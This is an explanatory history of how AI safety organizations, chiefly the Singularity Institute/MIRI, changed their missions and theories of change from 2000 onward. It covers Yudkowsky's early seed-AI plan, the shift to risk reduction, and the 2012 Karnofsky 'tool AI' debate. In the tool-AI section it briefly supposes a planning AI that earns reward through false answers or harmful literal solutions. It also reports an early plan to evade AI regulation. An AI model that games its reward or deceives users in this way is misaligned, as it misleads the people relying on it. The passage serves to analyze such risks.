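# How AI safety organizations changed their stated missions and theories of change, 2000–2026

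## Missions, theories of change, and how to tell a real change from new wording

AI safety organizations are the nonprofits, university institutes, funders, companies and government bodies that try to prevent harm from advanced artificial intelligence (AI), especially a global catastrophe. Eliezer Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded the oldest, the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, in July 2000. The institute gave its purpose as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence" on its tax returns for 2000 to 2006, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety*. It is now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and campaigns to halt the development of smarter-than-human AI.

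Few organizations have reversed themselves completely. But OpenAI has rewritten its mission statement, the field's main private donor has changed its name, and the British and American governments have dropped the word "safety" from the names of their AI safety institutes. Some changes of this kind redirect a great deal of money and research, while others change little besides names or wording.

### Mission, strategy and theory of change

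A mission statement is an organization's formal statement of its purpose, and it is usually very broad. *What Are Intended Impact and Theory of Change* (Waldron, Trusty and colleagues, 2020), a guide for nonprofit managers, points out that a typical mission would fit almost any combination of programs, so it is inspiring but not much help in deciding what to fund. A strategy sets out where the organization's time, people and money go. A theory of change is the chain of steps by which the organization expects its work to achieve its mission.

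Two groups can share the mission of preventing an AI catastrophe but have different theories of change. One might prove theorems because its members think the danger comes from nobody knowing how to give a very capable machine the right goals. They expect mathematics to lead to understanding and then to a safe design, which whoever builds the machine will adopt. The other might lobby for a treaty because its members think companies will build the machine long before any such science is ready, so they want governments to forbid it and buy time. The groups differ because a theory of change contains an implicit analysis of what causes the problem, as *Logic Models*, Stanford PACS's short primer on nonprofit planning, points out. People who change their minds about the cause will want a new theory of change, and they can adopt one without changing the mission.

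Ordinary charities can also change what they do without changing their mission statements. Waldron and colleagues follow YW Boston, a local branch of the YWCA, which had six programs, a budget under $3 million and the same mission as every other branch, to eliminate racism and empower women. Its leaders decided that their particular contribution would be to get more women of color into leadership positions in the city. They closed the health program, the high school leadership program and the youth-police dialogues, and concentrated on the other three programs, but the mission statement stayed the same.

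*Taking Nonprofits at Their Word* (Berlan 2013), a dissertation on how nonprofits change, opens with a similar case. Within a year of appointing a head of programs, a charity moved from scattered one-off projects to a long-term presence in particular communities, without writing a new mission statement or promoting a new plan. Berlan still counts this as a change of mission, because a different interpretation of the old mission statement now guided decisions.

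### Five terms that overlap

*Friendly AI* was the Singularity Institute's term for an AI designed to keep goals that are good for humanity even as it redesigns itself to become more capable.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term *existential risk* in a 2002 paper. The Alignment Forum's entry *Existential risk* gives the definition as a risk whose bad outcome would either wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A permanent worldwide tyranny could therefore qualify even if nobody died, but a disaster that killed millions would not qualify if it allowed a full recovery. The term also covers dangers unrelated to AI, such as engineered pandemics, so an organization whose mission is to reduce existential risk can change which dangers it works on without changing its stated mission.

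*Alignment* means making an AI system pursue the goals its designers or users intend, and is also the name of the research field devoted to this. Its everyday use has drifted. *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, an essay by a founding research director of the British government's AI safety institute, dates this change to GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. GPT-3 could do many tasks but did not follow instructions, because it had been trained only to predict the next word. Alignment techniques made models like it usable as products, and researchers then began to use "alignment" for getting a language model to do what people want. The older problem was getting a powerful AI to *want* what people want, reliably enough to trust it with real power. The essay separates both from what its author calls assurance, which is finding out whether the training worked. A company that says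 it has doubled its alignment staff may therefore have hired people for any of three different jobs.

*AI safety* is the wider field of preventing harm from AI, though many people use the term only for the most extreme risks. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces the field to Bostrom and Yudkowsky and credits a 2016 paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, with turning their philosophical worries into a technical agenda. The 2016 paper listed five problems, including harmful side effects, systems that exploit loopholes in their reward signal, and failures in unfamiliar conditions. *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one*, the companion to the essay on alignment by the same author, covers the term's later history. The author believes that people worried about extinction took up the phrase "AI safety" around 2015, partly to gain legitimacy by including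 problems such as self-driving car crashes, and that some of them later promoted "AI existential safety" to undo this broadening. This is one insider's reading of other people's motives, but it fits the essay's opening anecdote, in which a researcher said they did alignment, "not that crazy safety stuff", when five years earlier the same person might have said the opposite.

The boundary of AI safety has remained unsettled since. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, argue that the field should include all work aimed at reducing harm from AI, including work on bias and privacy, and they show that researchers often treat those topics as marginal. They think the label matters because it affects who gets funding and whom governments consult as experts. Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, calls AI safety a "boundary object", a term loose enough for groups to cooperate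 under it without agreeing on what it means. In Wang's example, the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights treats discrimination as a safety matter, while a 2024 California safety bill dealt mainly with mass casualties and huge financial losses. A model could therefore meet the standards of either document while failing those of the other.

*AI governance* covers the laws, institutions, agreements and company rules that shape how people build and use AI, along with research on them. Harding and Kirk-Giannini include governance proposals within AI safety, while other writers list the two separately. Organizations that moved from "safety" to "governance" have changed anywhere from very little of their work to all of it.

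### Who does the work

Five kinds of organization appear in this history, and they answer to different people. Independent nonprofits such as MIRI depend on a board and on donors. University institutes, such as the Future of Humanity Institute that Bostrom founded at Oxford in 2005, also need the goodwill of a host university. Funders choose which of the others grow. The most important has been Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic build the systems whose dangers they study and need investors and customers. Government institutes, which Britain and the United States began to set up in 2023, work for ministers and can lose their remit at an election.

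Researchers account for a smaller share of the field's recorded activity than they once did. *A genealogy of AI safety*, a dataset of 323 events that runs to June 2026, attributes 56 percent of activity in 2005–2013 to researchers. For 2024–2026, it attributes 29 percent to researchers, 26 percent to industry and 24 percent to government. The compiler warns that the counts partly reflect search effort, which was much greater for recent years, so only the direction of the change is reliable. The dataset also dates MIRI by its change of mission rather than its legal founding in 2000. It uses 2005, when, in the compiler's account, the organization, then called the Singularity Institute, reoriented toward AI risk.

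People move among all five kinds of organization. *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed et al., 2024) describes a single community spread across companies, universities and policy organizations, and held together by web forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. Because their staff read the same forums, organizations that adopt the same new phrase in the same year may not have reached it independently.

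### What the sources are good for

The most convenient record is Form 990, the annual return that US tax-exempt nonprofits file with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). The IRS tells filers to give the mission that their governing body has adopted, or to write "None" if there isn't one. They must also report programs they have ended, significant new programs, significant changes to existing ones, and spending on their three largest. Because filers answer the same questions every year, a reader can compare returns and date a change to within about a year. OpenAI's filings, for example, show that its mission statement changed several times.

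Form 990 entries are short, however, and give no reasons. The summary line on the first page is even less precise, because filers can describe either their mission or their main activities there. Companies without a nonprofit arm, British universities and government institutes don't file the form.

Charities may also word their tax returns to suit the people who read them. In 2025 ProPublica compared charities' new returns with the previous year's and found that more than 1,000 had removed or toned down language about race and inequality after President Trump ordered action against diversity programs. AI4ALL, an education charity, stopped describing its students as "historically excluded talent". Several groups told ProPublica that nothing had really changed. The National Association of Community Health Centers distinguished the mission on its tax form from its actual mission, and the head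 of a staffing charity called the edit a business decision. A lawyer who advises nonprofits had suggested removing the terms from public documents while reaffirming the commitment directly to supporters. About half of the charities that made these edits reported no government funding, so losing grants can't have been the only worry.

Strategy posts, the plans and essays that organizations publish on their own sites and on forums, give reasons that tax forms leave out. They often name the options that leaders rejected. But leaders write them with donors and possible recruits in mind. They also describe intentions, so they should not be read as a record of work done. Waldron and colleagues advise that a theory of change should be "a target, not a mirror", meaning that it should set out what the organization will do, not just list what it already does.

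Retrospectives have the opposite fault, because people who know how things turned out tend to give the past more order than it had. Golden (1992), in *The Past Is the Past or Is It*, asked chief executives to report their firms' current strategy, and two years later asked them what it had been at the time of the first survey. The two answers did not match in 58 percent of cases. Golden attributed the errors to faulty memory or to a wish to make past behavior look good. Miller, Cardinal and Glick (1997), in *Retrospective Reports In Organizational Research*, re-examined this evidence, so the exact percentage should be treated with some caution. Still, Golden's executives had to remember only two years back, while MIRI's retrospective of its strategies covers more than two decades. When a later memory disagrees with a document from the time, the document deserves more trust.

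### Budget, staff and published work

Given sources like these, the practical test of a new mission is whether the organization's budget, staff and published work changed along with the wording. The change is real if all three changed, and only the wording is new if none of them has changed after a couple of years. Sometimes the work changes first and the stated mission is updated later or never, as in Berlan's opening example.

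Each measure can mislead. Open Philanthropy's spending on technical AI safety rose from $6.56 million in 2016 to $43.2 million in 2017, but *A genealogy of AI safety* attributes most of the increase to one $30 million grant to OpenAI. The same dataset gives Open Philanthropy's total as $177 million or $305 million, depending on whether you add up individual grants or annual totals, and mixing the two methods would show a change that never happened.

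Staff numbers are harder to distort than job titles. When Teach for America retreated from its diversity commitments, ProPublica reports, the same executive stayed on as "chief of experience and belonging". Employees' understanding of their work also matters. In a general-audience article for The Conversation, *What the staff does matters more than what's in an organization's mission*, Berlan reports that many nonprofit employees had a clear sense of the mission but could not recall its official wording. This shared understanding, Berlan writes, changed more often than the text and guided the work more closely.

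Publications lag behind decisions, and some groups keep results private, as MIRI chose to do by default from late 2018. The number of papers on a topic doesn't track its grant funding either. Research on the internal workings of AI models produced 657 papers in 2025, by the dataset's count, but received only about $1 million in itemized grants over the whole period. Much of that work happens inside companies, whose payrolls don't appear in grant lists.

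Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. *A genealogy of AI safety* calls the change genuine because the institute's agenda moved to cyberattacks that AI carries out on its own, and cites the institute's tests of two models on a simulated network attack in April 2026. Published work is the right kind of evidence, but these tests came more than a year after the renaming and don't show whether the institute cut anything else to make room, which budgets and staff lists would show more clearly.

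### Four possible causes

A real change has four likely causes, and new evidence about AI is the one that reflects best on an organization. Leaders nearly always say that they changed course because they learned something, which is sometimes true. GPT-3, for example, turned a problem that many researchers had dismissed into a practical one. Evidence is the better explanation when organizations with different funders change course soon after the same result, and when people give up work on which they had staked their reputations.

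The second cause is the need for credibility. An organization that wants professors or officials to listen may adopt their vocabulary, as seems to have happened in the 2015 shift to "AI safety." In such cases, one would expect the wording to change more than the research. The third cause is money. When funding drives the change, the new plan follows a large grant, or the loss of one, and resembles the funder's priorities. The collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in November 2022 is a useful natural experiment because it cut off the FTX Future Fund's grants for reasons unrelated to AI. The fourth cause is political opportunity. A summit or a change of government makes some goals achievable and others dangerous to mention. The removal of "safety" from the name of the US AI Safety Institute in 2025, under a new administration, looks like an example.

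These causes often occur together, and timing alone can't always separate them. OpenAI's release of ChatGPT at the end of 2022 was evidence about AI, and it also brought public attention, donors and politicians. *A genealogy of AI safety* reports that grants for governance work came to only $0.4 million in 2018 but had reached $3.6 million by 2021. They nearly tripled in 2022, to $10.3 million, and rose again in 2023, to $18.4 million. ChatGPT was available for only about a month of 2022, so something else started this rise, although the paper says that governance "exploded after ChatGPT".

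Berlan's dissertation compared two explanations of why nonprofits change, outside pressure and internal argument, using 14 years of data on 152 internationally active organizations and four detailed case studies. It found little support for the outside-pressure explanation. The case studies suggested that change comes from internal politics, in which people form coalitions around rival readings of the mission and the winners redirect the organization. Four cases are a small sample, and established international charities differ from young AI groups with a handful of donors. But a new AI result or grant has no effect on an organization until someone inside wins an argument about what it means, so it is worth checking who left in the months after a mission changed.

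## 2000–2011: The Singularity Institute moves from building AI to reducing its risks

Yudkowsky had planned most of the Singularity Institute's work before the institute existed. In *The Plan to Singularity* (2000), he defined the Singularity as the technological creation of a smarter-than-human intelligence. He proposed to reach it by building a "seed AI", a program that would start out less intelligent than a person but be able to redesign itself. Each redesign would make it better at the next one. He wanted the program finished by 2010, preferably by 2005.

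Yudkowsky was in a hurry to build AI because he considered nanotechnology, engineering at the scale of molecules, the technology most likely to wipe out humanity. He reasoned that a mind far beyond ours would have the power to prevent that, so AI had to be developed before nanotechnology.

Yudkowsky didn't think one team could write such a program alone. He planned for volunteers to develop an open-source core with the help of a new programming language called Flare. Companies would adopt it because it made software cheaper to write and debug, an industry would grow around it, and a small nonprofit would pay for the final stage. He expected part of the public to react badly, and he wanted supporters to fight attempts to regulate AI, or to evade the rules if they passed. He named Australia and China as places where the programmers could go. MIRI now campaigns for far stricter AI regulation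 than any he expected then.

After the institute opened in July 2000, Yudkowsky marked much of this as obsolete. A private team would now design the seed AI, with no open-source project and perhaps no AI industry. But the goal stayed the same. The institute received its tax exemption in 2001 and announced it through the nanotechnology group Foresight. In the announcement, *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, it said its long-term purpose was to "directly implement the Singularity" by building and teaching the seed AI itself.

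### Why Yudkowsky stopped expecting intelligence to bring morality

In a retrospective on its strategy, MIRI (2024) explains that its founders wanted smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible because they assumed that greater intelligence brings greater morality. If that were true, the goals programmers gave an AI would hardly matter. Yet the institute's first mission statement already called for a "Friendly" AI, and in 2001 Yudkowsky published *Creating Friendly AI*, a long technical work on how to design an AI's goals. He explained the apparent contradiction in a series of blog posts in 2008.

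The assumption rested on a 1997 argument that Yudkowsky reconstructs in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*. Either life has a meaning or it doesn't. If it doesn't, all outcomes are worth the same, so that possibility doesn't affect which action has the highest expected value. Yudkowsky therefore felt entitled to act as though life had a meaning. Philosophers had failed to find it in 2,500 years, but he thought a superintelligence could. In his view, anyone who objected that the machine might kill everybody was claiming either that killing everybody was right or that nothing was right, and if nothing was right, building the machine wasn't wrong.

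The arithmetic is correct, but the argument rests on the unstated and mistaken premise that a mind that works out what is right must then do it. Yudkowsky later wrote that he had simply equated what people mean by "right" with whatever logic could compel any mind at all.

Yudkowsky's first doubt, in 2000, seemed minor to him. Some people might prefer that an AI not kill them even if life had no meaning. Brian Atkins, who was funding the institute, was presumably one of them, and Yudkowsky felt that he owed Atkins a project Atkins would not regret helping. As he recalls in *That Tiny Note of Discord*, he therefore began to design a fallback morality as insurance, in case a superintelligence failed to find one by itself. In the institute's founding mission, "Friendly AI" referred to this fallback.

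In 2001, Yudkowsky still treated planning for AI's dangers as insurance. In *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth*, he describes adding a contingency plan to his old strategy and changing very little else, since he still meant to start coding as soon as the money arrived. He credits himself with giving up the open-source project at this stage, and implies that he did so because of his new sense of danger. But in a note he added to *The Plan to Singularity*, he attributes the decision to his having come to think that a seed AI would need fewer resources. The note is probably more reliable because he wrote it at the time.

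Yudkowsky gave up this assumption while writing science fiction. He had been comparing human intelligence with natural selection, which also produces intricate designs but has no foresight. For his story, he needed a third thing, a physical effect that forced one particular outcome without any thinking. In *My Naturalistic Awakening*, he explains that all three steer the future into a narrow range of possibilities. He called anything that does this an optimization process. A powerful AI of this kind needs a model of which actions lead to which outcomes and a utility function, which ranks the outcomes. A better model makes the AI more effective, but the ranking can be anything. Yudkowsky later concluded that his 1997 design would have wiped out humanity and turned everything within reach into general-purpose tools, such as computers with no programs to run.

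A commenter named Roko objected that not every mind is an optimizer of this sort. That is a fair criticism of the general theory, but the original assumption is still false if even one highly capable design can have bad goals.

### Was it 2002, 2003 or 2005?

In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky (2008) dates the realization to late 2002, although he says elsewhere in the series that he isn't sure of the order of events or even the year. MIRI says it shifted its focus around 2003. Encyclopedia accounts tend to give 2005, as *A genealogy of AI safety* does.

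Yudkowsky's beliefs changed before 2005. In a December 2004 message to a mailing list about superintelligence, he referred to the "inevitable benevolence" of superintelligences as something he had been wrong about earlier in life. The institute moved from the Atlanta area to the San Francisco Bay Area in February 2005, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, and gave talks on AI and existential risk at Stanford and elsewhere that year. Yudkowsky also wrote his chapters for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a volume that Bostrom co-edited, in 2005. The dates fit together if he changed his mind in late 2002, the institute changed its plans in 2003, and outsiders could see the difference by 2005.

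Money and respectability don't explain this change well. Atkins was already funding the institute to build an AI, and Yudkowsky recalls that telling other AGI researchers "I'm not ready to write code" meant a steep loss of status. His account comes from a blog that taught people how to correct their own errors, so he had an obvious use for a dramatic example. But the cancellation of Flare in 2003, two years after its launch, is independent evidence that the coding plan had stalled.

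### What the institute did next

The next large piece of theory, *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004), revised Yudkowsky's definition of Friendliness, "the objective or thing-we're-trying-to-do". Roughly, the AI would work out what people would want if they knew more and could think better, and act on that. This made the AI's goal depend on human beings, whereas in the 1997 argument the machine was supposed to discover a morality that bound every possible mind.

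The institute also began to seek public support. It appointed Tyler Emerson as executive director in March 2004. That year, in the first issue of its bulletin, *The SIAI Voice*, it announced a website called 3 Laws Unsafe, timed to coincide with the film *I, Robot*. The investor Peter Thiel matched $100,000 of donations in the winter of 2005–2006, and in May 2006 the institute held the first Singularity Summit, at Stanford. The Summit grew into a yearly conference with about 1,000 attendees, which the institute used to spread its message, raise money and meet researchers. The conference was only loosely related to research on AI goals, and when the institute sold it in December 2012, Joshua Fox, a supporter, said it had always been "off-topic".

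OpenCog fitted the institute's shift toward reducing risk even less well. In 2007 the institute made Ben Goertzel its director of research, and in 2008 it gave a grant to start OpenCog, his open-source AGI project. Eleven interns worked on the code that summer through a Google program. The institute was funding open-source AGI development six years after its co-founder had decided that nobody, himself included, was ready to write the code. Emerson left in early 2009, the institute de-emphasized OpenCog, and Goertzel stepped down as research director in 2010. In *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, Goertzel accepted that AGI might be an existential risk but complained that the institute made much stronger claims and had never clearly argued for them.

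The tax returns follow the same course. Timelines Wiki transcribes three missions from them for these years.

| Tax years | Main purpose | Further purposes |
|---|---|---|
| 2000–2006 | "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence" | None |
| 2007–2009 | "To develop safe, stable and self-modifying Artificial General Intelligence" | Support research and a research community, for AGI as well as for "Safe and Friendly" AI |
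| 2010–2012 | "To develop the theory and particulars of safe self-improving Artificial Intelligence" | Support research and a community for safe AGI; "improve the probability of humanity surviving future technological advances" |

Under the 2007 mission, the institute would still produce a machine, but it would also gather other researchers, who could work on AGI in general. That broad scope suited an organization that had just hired Goertzel. In 2010, the year Goertzel stepped down, the community's subject narrowed to *safe* AGI. The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that the wording followed an internal argument about the institute's purpose.

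The 2010 mission makes two larger changes. The institute could now fulfil its main purpose through theory alone, without building anything, and the last clause covers any technology that might end humanity, not only AI. The mission also drops the word "Friendly", although Friendly AI remained the institute's main research topic. In MIRI's *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, an introduction written around 2010, the institute still called the promotion of Friendly AI its primary approach. It described itself as "too small" to do all the research and hoped to get others started. It also thought a treaty to restrict AI would be very hard to enforce because the benefits of AI were so large.

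### Teaching rationality as a way to make AI safe

The institute's best-known work from these years was its writing on how to think. In April 2003 Yudkowsky told the same mailing list that the institute needed "extremely bright programmers" and that he hoped to attract them with a book about rationality. Readers would learn to reason carefully, some would then follow the argument about AI to its conclusion, and a few of those would become researchers or donors.

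This came from Yudkowsky's diagnosis of his own mistake. He concluded that he had been good at finding flaws in other people's arguments but had never tried as hard to find them in his favorite belief. In most engineering, a test exposes that kind of error, but he compared building a superintelligence to stepping on ground that might hide a landmine. He thought the people working on it would have to be right before they had any feedback, so their habits of reasoning mattered more than usual.

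The book began as blog posts, known as the Sequences, which Yudkowsky wrote on *Overcoming Bias*, a blog that the economist Robin Hanson had started in November 2006. Yudkowsky used the posts to launch the website LessWrong in February 2009 and finished the series that April. By 2011 LessWrong had more than 100,000 visitors a month and local groups in over 20 places.

This writing worked as recruitment. The institute reported that many participants in its Visiting Fellows program had first found it through LessWrong, and several of its larger donors first heard of it through *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a fan fiction that Yudkowsky began publishing in 2010. When the Singularity Institute (2010) advertised summer fellowships to LessWrong readers, it described its task as "averting human extinction". There is much less evidence that the writing led anyone outside this circle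 to make better decisions about AI. The writing also took up the time of the institute's main theorist.

### The strategic plan of August 2011

By 2011 the institute had a conference, a large website, volunteers and visiting fellows, but it had published little research. Outsiders had noticed, and one LessWrong post, *What I would like the SIAI to publish*, asked for the probabilities and the chain of reasoning that had led the institute to make Friendly AI its top priority.

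The Singularity Institute's *Strategic Plan* (2011) opens with another new mission: "To ensure that the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence benefits society". The tax returns for 2011 and 2012 kept the wording from 2010, so the institute had two missions at once. The new one doesn't specify who will create the intelligence or whether the institute will do any technical work.

The plan's first strategy was to solve open problems in Friendly AI theory, mainly by finding capable people at universities and at events such as the mathematics and programming olympiads. The second was to gather people and money through LessWrong and the Summit, which was starting to make a profit. The third was to run the organization properly, with audited accounts, a larger board and written job descriptions. This was overdue, as two former employees had stolen about $119,000 in 2009. The leaders also wanted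 another organization to take over rationality training so the institute could concentrate on research.

The institute's leaders said openly that publishing more research would make direct progress on the mission and also "improve the credibility of our organization", which would help it raise funds and attract talented collaborators. This is good evidence that the institute turned to research partly for credibility and money, and its leaders saw no conflict between those motives and the mission.

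The plan put research first, but most of what the institute could already afford was outreach. If donations stayed level, it would invite four to eight more research associates, redesign its website, expand its volunteer program, and have Yudkowsky "return to Friendly AI research" once he finished his books on rationality. It would hire two more full-time researchers only if it raised another $500,000.

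### Was it a bad plan from the start?

Some critics thought the institute was too slow. Shane Legg, an AI researcher who co-founded DeepMind two years later, argued in the comments on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* that anyone who tried to solve Friendliness without a concrete AGI design would miss important things and take longer than the people who just built an AGI. He expected the institute to lose the race and thought its work would probably not matter. Yudkowsky replied that Friendliness couldn't be a separate module, so the institute's research was AGI research that ruled out unstable designs. Another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, added that there is no point in building an AGI first if it kills you.

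Wei Dai, a computer engineer who took part in these discussions for years, thought the institute shouldn't have been trying to build an AI at all. In *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, Dai (2025) quotes his 2004 message suggesting that the institute might do more good by "highlighting the dangers of unsafe AI" and exploring other routes, such as raising human intelligence. In the 2025 essay, he goes further and argues that the plan was bad even given what people knew then, and would have been bad even if alignment had turned out to be technically easy.

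The central argument is that a small team, working fast and in secret, can't find every hidden flaw in a design of this kind, so it can never be confident enough to switch the machine on. The plan therefore achieves nothing if the team is careful, and is reckless if the team switches the machine on anyway. As a comparison, Dai points to cryptographic systems whose published security proofs survived open review, but which failed years later because an assumption in the proof was wrong.

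Dai adds that the AI would have run on Yudkowsky's disputed philosophy of ethics. Success would have given a few people power over everyone else, and most of the world would have refused permission if asked. The plan also encouraged rivals. Legg first encountered the idea of AGI in a talk Yudkowsky gave in 2000, and Yudkowsky later introduced DeepMind's founders to Thiel, who invested.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who described his reply as partly devil's advocacy, answered that listing the plan's faults doesn't refute it, because its defenders already called it terrible but thought the alternatives were worse. If the institute held back, someone else would build a superintelligence with the same hidden flaws and concentration of power, and probably with less care. Byrnes also distinguished building Friendly AI from talking about it. DeepMind's founders may have learned from the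 talk, but they had little reason to fear that a tiny nonprofit would beat them, and publicity about dangerous AI was what Dai had asked for in 2004. The talk in 2000 also came before Yudkowsky took the danger seriously, so if it helped start a race, the fault lies with the original plan to accelerate AI.

Dai preferred producing more exceptionally intelligent people, for example through embryo selection, and delaying AI until they grew up. In December 2002, Yudkowsky wrote that he would like to see research on human enhancement, but that it would need at least $100 million a year to get started and too few people cared. Byrnes doubted that more geniuses would help, because they would speed up dangerous AI research as well as safe research.

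Yudkowsky had addressed the question of power in a 2008 debate with Hanson. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, he denied that such a project amounted to "total war on the rest of humanity" and pictured a superintelligence that set up better rules for the world and then faded into the background. This describes a well-behaved machine but gives outsiders no reason to trust the people building it. Dai's dilemma is hard to escape for the same reason. Yudkowsky had said in 2008 that nobody should proceed without knowing it was safe, but neither he nor Byrnes showed how a small private team could know that.

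Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, questioned whether the institute had planned to build an AI. During about a decade of regular contact with MIRI's researchers, Habryka had understood the aim as making progress on alignment, growing a research field and helping decision-makers think clearly. Dai replied that the dispute was about an earlier period. The founding documents support Dai, and even the mission the institute adopted in 2013 allowed it to build an AI "as necessary". But the 2011 strategic plan, which is detailed enough to include a records retention policy, has no step in which the institute builds one.

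## 2012–2016: The Singularity Institute becomes MIRI and turns to mathematics

In May 2012, nine months after the Singularity Institute published its strategic plan, Holden Karnofsky, co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, advised donors not to support the institute. GiveWell looks for the charities that do the most good per dollar, and people had repeatedly asked it to assess the institute. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky wrote that the institute's research would probably make no difference, but that if it did, it would make human extinction more likely.

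Karnofsky asked readers to suppose that the institute had built a superintelligence with a formal argument that its goals were Friendly, and that 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked the argument. He still put the chance of catastrophe above 90 percent if the institute switched the machine on. The programmers might have specified the goals incorrectly, chosen goals with unforeseen consequences, or given the AI a faulty model of the world. He argued that complex plans usually fail unless people can test and correct them, and that this plan could not be tested.

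Karnofsky's alternative was "tool" AI. Google Maps, for example, compares routes and displays the best one, and the driver decides whether to take it. Tools and agents both calculate which action scores highest on some measure, but a tool displays the answer and the reasons for it, while an agent carries out the action. Karnofsky thought programmers could nearly always separate the calculation from the execution and leave the execution out. He argued that people could then experiment safely, and could even use a very capable tool to help work out what Friendly goals would be, which would make any theory written beforehand obsolete. He complained that the institute had barely discussed the idea.

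Karnofsky also doubted that the institute was suited to its task. Its staff seemed to believe they were unusually rational, but he saw no achievements to support this. They appeared to spend most of their time on blog posts and rationality training, not on AI theory. The 2009 theft had cost the institute more than a fifth of that year's $541,080 budget. He suggested that donors who cared about existential risk put their money in a fund and wait for a better organization.

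### The institute's replies

Luke Muehlhauser, who had joined the staff in September 2011 and soon became executive director, read a draft of the critique. He replied that Karnofsky's complaints were either "correct (especially re: past organizational competence)" or wrong in ways the institute had not yet clearly explained in writing. He said that when he first phoned the institute's advisors, most told him that nobody there had ever asked for their advice. He defended the blog posts and conferences by arguing that a research team would need at least a few million dollars a year and a supply of gifted people who cared about the problem, and that the institute had to build an audience to get either.

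In his reply, Karnofsky distinguished three possible missions for the institute: to build a Friendly AGI, to write a theory that another team could use, or to do whatever reduced the risk from AI. Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky had answered several of his objections by describing the mission broadly. But donors can't easily check whether an organization is achieving a broad mission, so Karnofsky wanted stronger evidence that such an organization was exceptional. The institute narrowed its work considerably the following year, in line with this criticism, although Muehlhauser had begun his reforms before Karnofsky published.

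*Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (Yudkowsky, 2012) answered the argument about tools. A planning program has to choose which plans to show and how to explain them, and Yudkowsky thought specifying that choice safely would be as hard as specifying an agent's goals. Programmers might reward the program for plans whose consequences the user understands correctly. A sick man then asks for the cheapest way to get rid of his disease, reads the program's accurate prediction that he will soon die of it, and kills himself, which ends the disease at no cost. If the programmers reward good outcomes instead of accurate understanding, false answers could earn the program more reward. Users also couldn't check many of its answers. If it recommended a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, they would have to rely on its prediction of how the protein would fold.

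Yudkowsky concluded that a safe tool would need much the same research and the same specialists as a safe agent. He also disputed that software normally waits for approval, noting that cars adjust their fuel mix and trading programs place orders within microseconds because asking a person first would not be worthwhile.

Karnofsky predicted more accurately how general-purpose AI would first appear. GPT-3 and the first version of ChatGPT produced text for people to read, and nobody had given them an explicit goal to pursue in the world. In October 2013 Yudkowsky guessed that building an AI that answered questions without having goals would take 50 more years of work than building a Friendly AI. Very capable question-answering systems arrived within ten years, though researchers still argue about whether they have goals of some kind.

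AI models didn't remain tools, however. Developers connected them to software that carries out the steps the models write, and the models now work through long tasks without a person approving each step. Karnofsky was right that programmers could separate calculation from execution, but this also made execution easy to add. Yudkowsky had explained that they would want to add it because human approval is slow and expensive. The models' internal workings also remain hard to read, so their explanations don't give the clear view of their reasoning that Karnofsky expected from a tool.

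Karnofsky had considered that people might build agents to get ahead of their rivals. He thought they would ignore a theory of Friendliness as readily as any other advice to be careful, so security measures would be needed to stop them. This argument has held up better than his claim that tools would be the default.

### A more general name

Singularity University bought the Singularity Summit from the Singularity Institute, which agreed as part of the deal to change its name so that people would stop confusing the two organizations. In January 2013 the institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

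The institute needed a new name because of the sale, and it chose a general one for credibility. In its announcement, MIRI conceded that the name didn't describe its work in any detail and called this "a feature, not a bug". Researchers had told it during its market research that they could feel awkward working for an organization whose name sounded narrow or "partisan". They had also advised choosing a very general name because an organization's activities can change. MIRI gave the Santa Fe Institute and the Institute for Advanced Study as examples. The choice was also practical, since MIRI could keep the name when it later turned from research to campaigning.

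MIRI told supporters that it still had the mission from its 2011 plan, but it had kept only research from its three earlier activities. It no longer ran the Summit, and a new organization, the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), had taken over the rationality training.

### Why mathematics?

MIRI (2013) explained its new priorities that April in the post *MIRI's Strategy for 2013*. It would put less effort into public outreach because it doubted that more outreach would achieve much, and because more prestigious organizations were better placed to do it. The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford had recently expanded its outreach, and the new Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge was starting to do the same.

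MIRI then had to choose among several kinds of research. It had written many papers explaining its ideas to newcomers, but Bostrom was finishing a book on superintelligence that would do much of this explaining. Strategic research, which asks how AI will develop and what might help, was valuable but hard to hire for, because few people knew enough to contribute. The philosophical problems of Friendly AI, such as what it means to extrapolate human values, had the same drawback and were so confusing that nobody could yet state them precisely.

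Mathematicians could quickly understand a precisely stated problem and enjoy working on it even if they didn't care about AI risk. MIRI called this academic "traction". As evidence, it cited Fields medalist Timothy Gowers, who had commented on a draft result within hours of its appearing on MIRI's blog. MIRI also believed it had an advantage over other groups in this area because Yudkowsky had done more than anyone to develop the technical side of Friendly AI.

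Most of these reasons explain why MIRI could get mathematics done and noticed, not why mathematics would make AI safe. The post's scientific case is brief. MIRI called a stable, self-improving AI with humane values one promising way to reduce the danger, and hoped that the philosophical problems involved would become mathematical ones over time, as Claude Shannon had turned the vague idea of information into a quantity.

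Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky gave a fuller account on October 27, 2013, when they met Karnofsky, Stanford computer science student Jacob Steinhardt, and Dario Amodei, a Stanford biophysicist who later co-founded Anthropic. MIRI (2014) published a summary of their disagreements and a 62-page transcript.

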